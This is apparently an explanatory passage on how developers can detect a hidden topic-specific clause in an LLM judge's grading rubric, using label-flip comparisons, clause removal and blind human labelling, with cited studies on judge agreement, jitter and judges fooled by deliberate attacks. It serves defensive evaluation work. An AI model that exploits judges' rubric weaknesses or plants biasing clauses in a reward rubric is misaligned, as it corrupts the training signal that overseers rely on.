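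Judges can also agree with each other for reasons that people don't share. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared scores for answers in eight Indian languages. The average correlation between scores for whether the language was acceptable was 0.36 both between two people and between two judges, but 0.21 between a judge and a person. The gap was much smaller on a criterion with checkable requirements, where judges reached 88% of the human level. Whether to prefer a referral is closer to a matter of taste than a checkable requirement.

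In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether clearer rubrics close this gap. They split rubrics into clauses, found those on which five judges disagreed most, and had a model rewrite them without seeing any human labels. On SummEval, a set of news summaries rated by experts, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069. Rewriting an equal number of other clauses had almost no effect, so choosing the disputed clauses mattered. But agreement with the experts changed by −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement improved by the standards they had set in advance.

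Han and Kim's explanation is that an ambiguous clause has several readings, and the rewriting model can't identify which one the human raters meant. Suppose a rubric asks for "appropriate care" on medicine questions. Some judges would reward a warning about the daily limit, and others a referral. If an editor resolved the ambiguity with the dose clause, the judges would agree more, but they might agree on the answer that users like less.

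Directly comparing judges with people is more informative. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) tested rubric edits with GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B as judges on student essays and instruction-following tasks. Adding context and representative examples, and scoring each criterion in a separate call, tended to increase agreement with human raters. Complicated rubrics tended to reduce it, as did a strict rule that ranked one essay above another only if it was at least as good on every criterion.

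But the gains depended on the judge. For word choice in one set of essays, adding context and examples to separate calls raised GPT-4o's rank correlation with people from 0.45 to 0.55 but lowered Llama's from 0.55 to 0.51. These correlations are averages over essays and instructions, so an edit could raise them and still contain a clause that does harm on a subject nobody rated.

High agreement among judges therefore shows that they read the rubric in much the same way, not that people would choose the same responses or that the rubric is hard to exploit. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) found that judges using one set of rubrics with high agreement (0.56) gave high scores to bad answers in 52% of deliberate attacks, compared with 30% for the set with the lowest agreement (0.32). Judges would probably agree very well on how to apply the dose clause, because it names both the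 subject and the winning response.

### Comparing the labels from both rubrics

A more useful comparison keeps the judge the same and changes the rubric. No researchers in these studies planted a clause about one subject and then tried to find it, so the procedure below combines methods tested on other problems.

The developer labels the same pairs under the seed rubric and the edited rubric, then groups the pairs by subject. For each subject $T$, the effect of the edit, $\Delta_T$, is the share of flipped verdicts minus the jitter on that subject. Weng and colleagues made the same subtraction for reworded policies, but over all their records at once. This needs no reference labels, so the developer can use the training pairs instead of a small benchmark.

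Under the assumptions of the earlier benchmark example, the clause changes about 55% of verdicts on medicine doses when the judge has 5% jitter. If 200 of 20,000 training pairs are about doses, that makes about 110 flips on doses, and jitter causes about 990 on the other pairs. The overall flip rate is 5.5% instead of 5%, a difference nobody would notice. But $\Delta_T$ is about 50 points for doses and close to zero for every other subject. Most of the dose flips also go towards the response with a referral, whereas jitter should move verdicts both ways.

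The developer has to measure jitter for its own judge, because jitter varies widely between judges. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four judges ten times on identical inputs at temperature 0. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts between runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found rates of 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, also at temperature 0.

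Jitter also varies between subjects. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% of its verdicts in Ayyagari's main experiment, but about 40% on the items where its verdicts ever changed. A subject with many close calls, such as poetry, could therefore have a high flip rate under any rubric, so $\Delta_T$ subtracts each subject's own jitter instead of the overall average. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs per judge. To save money, a developer could run each rubric once on every item and repeat the runs only for subjects that stand out.

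Small groups produce false alarms. If the developer splits the 20,000 pairs into 1,000 groups of 20, about three groups will have five or more flips from jitter alone. A group of dose pairs would have about 11, so the clause would still be obvious. But if the judge followed the clause so rarely that it changed only one dose verdict in six, a dose group would have about four flips, as would more than a dozen other groups by chance. A single group of all 200 dose pairs would have about 40 flips, against the 10 expected from jitter, and that difference is easy to see. Grouping the pairs coarsely as well as finely therefore makes sense.

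### Removing only the clause

If the edit contained other changes, a high flip rate on doses doesn't show which sentence caused it. The developer can remove the dose clause, keep everything else in the new rubric and label the dose pairs again. If the clause is responsible, the new labels should match those from the seed rubric, apart from about ten flips from jitter.

However, removing any sentence can change verdicts. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) studied judges that assess several criteria in one pass. Qwen3-32B gave a different verdict on 11% of HealthBench criteria when it considered them together instead of separately. Repeated runs agreed at least 98% of the time, so random variation between runs can't explain the difference.

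To control for this problem, the developer puts the dose clause back, removes a sentence of similar length that has nothing to do with medicine, and labels the pairs again. If both removals change the dose labels equally, the clause's meaning probably isn't the cause. Han and Kim made a similar comparison with other clauses, though they rewrote the clauses instead of removing them.

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of removal itself. The judge answered a list of yes-or-no checks about a report, and the report passed only if every answer was yes. Because the judge recorded each answer, the researchers could work out what the verdict would have been without a given check, without rerunning the judge. This method is reliable only if removing a check doesn't change the other answers. In their experiments, 2.1% to 3.5% of answers changed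 when the list got longer or shorter, about as many as when the judge was rerun on the same list. A rubric that asks for one overall preference has no separate answers to reuse, so the developer has to rerun the judge with the clause removed.

### Having people label the dose pairs

These comparisons would show that the clause changes dose labels, but not whether the new labels are worse. For that, the developer needs people to label pairs that meet the clause's condition. The labellers shouldn't see the rubric, since they may simply follow the dose clause. They should answer a general question, such as which response would better serve the person asking. The set should also include pairs on other subjects, so that the labellers don't guess what is being tested.

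A model isn't a good substitute for these labellers. Asgari and colleagues tried to repair a rubric that passed only 5.6% of correct reports by having a model write test cases. The judge's verdicts matched the model's intended ones on at least 71 of 72 test reports in each round, but after three rounds the rubric's pass rate for correct reports hadn't changed. The model had written the tests to the same mistaken standard as the rubric. One revision based on 36 labelled reports raised it to more than 80%.

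Suppose people label 60 of the 200 dose pairs, including 33 on which the verdict flipped. Only these 33 are useful for comparing the rubrics, because both rubrics gave the same verdict on the rest. The labellers agree with the seed rubric on 27 of them and with the new one on six. If the rubrics were equally good, a split this uneven would happen about three times in 10,000.

The developer should then read the six exceptions. Suppose they all involve a young child, a pregnancy or a possible overdose, while the other 27 are routine questions like the one about paracetamol. The evidence would then support deleting the clause and relabelling all the dose pairs without it. A narrower rule might be worthwhile, but six pairs are too few to justify one, so the developer would need to collect more pairs of that kind and test the rule in the same way.

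If the labellers had mostly preferred the referrals, the clause should stay, however odd it looked to a reviewer.

### What these tests can miss

A vague condition spreads the flips across subjects. If the clause covered "sensitive health questions", the judge might apply it to some questions about vitamins, diets and pets but not others, so no single subject would have a very high flip rate. The developer could instead collect the flipped pairs and look for what they have in common. This would also help with conditions that aren't about a subject, such as the distinction between harmful and benign intent in the drift study's SafeRLHF-RMB rubric.

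Several clauses can have the same effect. Suppose one sentence prefers referrals on dose questions, and another defines a "complete" medical answer as one that includes a referral. Removing either sentence may leave the labels unchanged, because the other still favors referrals. Asgari and colleagues describe the same problem with two checks that catch the same flawed report. Either check looks unnecessary while the other is present, so they recommend recalculating after every change.

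Adding each sentence to the seed rubric on its own would expose this kind of overlap, but it would miss two sentences that have an effect only together, such as one that defines "high-risk topics" to include medicine doses and another that prefers referrals on high-risk topics. To catch both cases, the developer has to test the seed rubric with each sentence added alone, the edited rubric with each sentence removed in turn, and the complete edit.

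A comparison cannot detect a change on a subject missing from the pairs. In one of Asgari and colleagues' experiments, a model revised a rubric for security reports. The revision changed no verdicts on the four computer systems used for checking, so an automatic test accepted it. On eight other systems, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 95.8% to 70.8% under the new rubric.

Training on a fixed set of pairs largely avoids this problem, because the developer can compare the labels on every pair the assistant will learn from. The comparison is harder when the judge scores new responses during training, because those responses don't exist yet. If the clause has a stated condition, the developer can write prompts that meet it and have the current assistant answer them. With a general rule in favour of brevity, the developer has no such condition to guide the choice of prompts.

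A low flip rate can be misleading too, since a clause might pass these tests only because a weak judge ignores it. When Bagaria and colleagues reversed criteria, their judge usually kept its verdict. A developer who later switches to a better judge should run the tests again. The comparison also can't find a bias already in the seed rubric, since both sets of labels would contain it. Removing old topic-specific clauses one at a time could still reveal it.

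Human labels settle the question only if people mostly agree. The examiners in the Thai bar exam study had the grading regulation and a model answer, but their agreement was only 0.36. If the labellers had split 17 to 16 on the flipped dose pairs, a majority vote would have hidden the disagreement. More labels would measure the split more precisely, but somebody would still have to decide how cautious the assistant should be.
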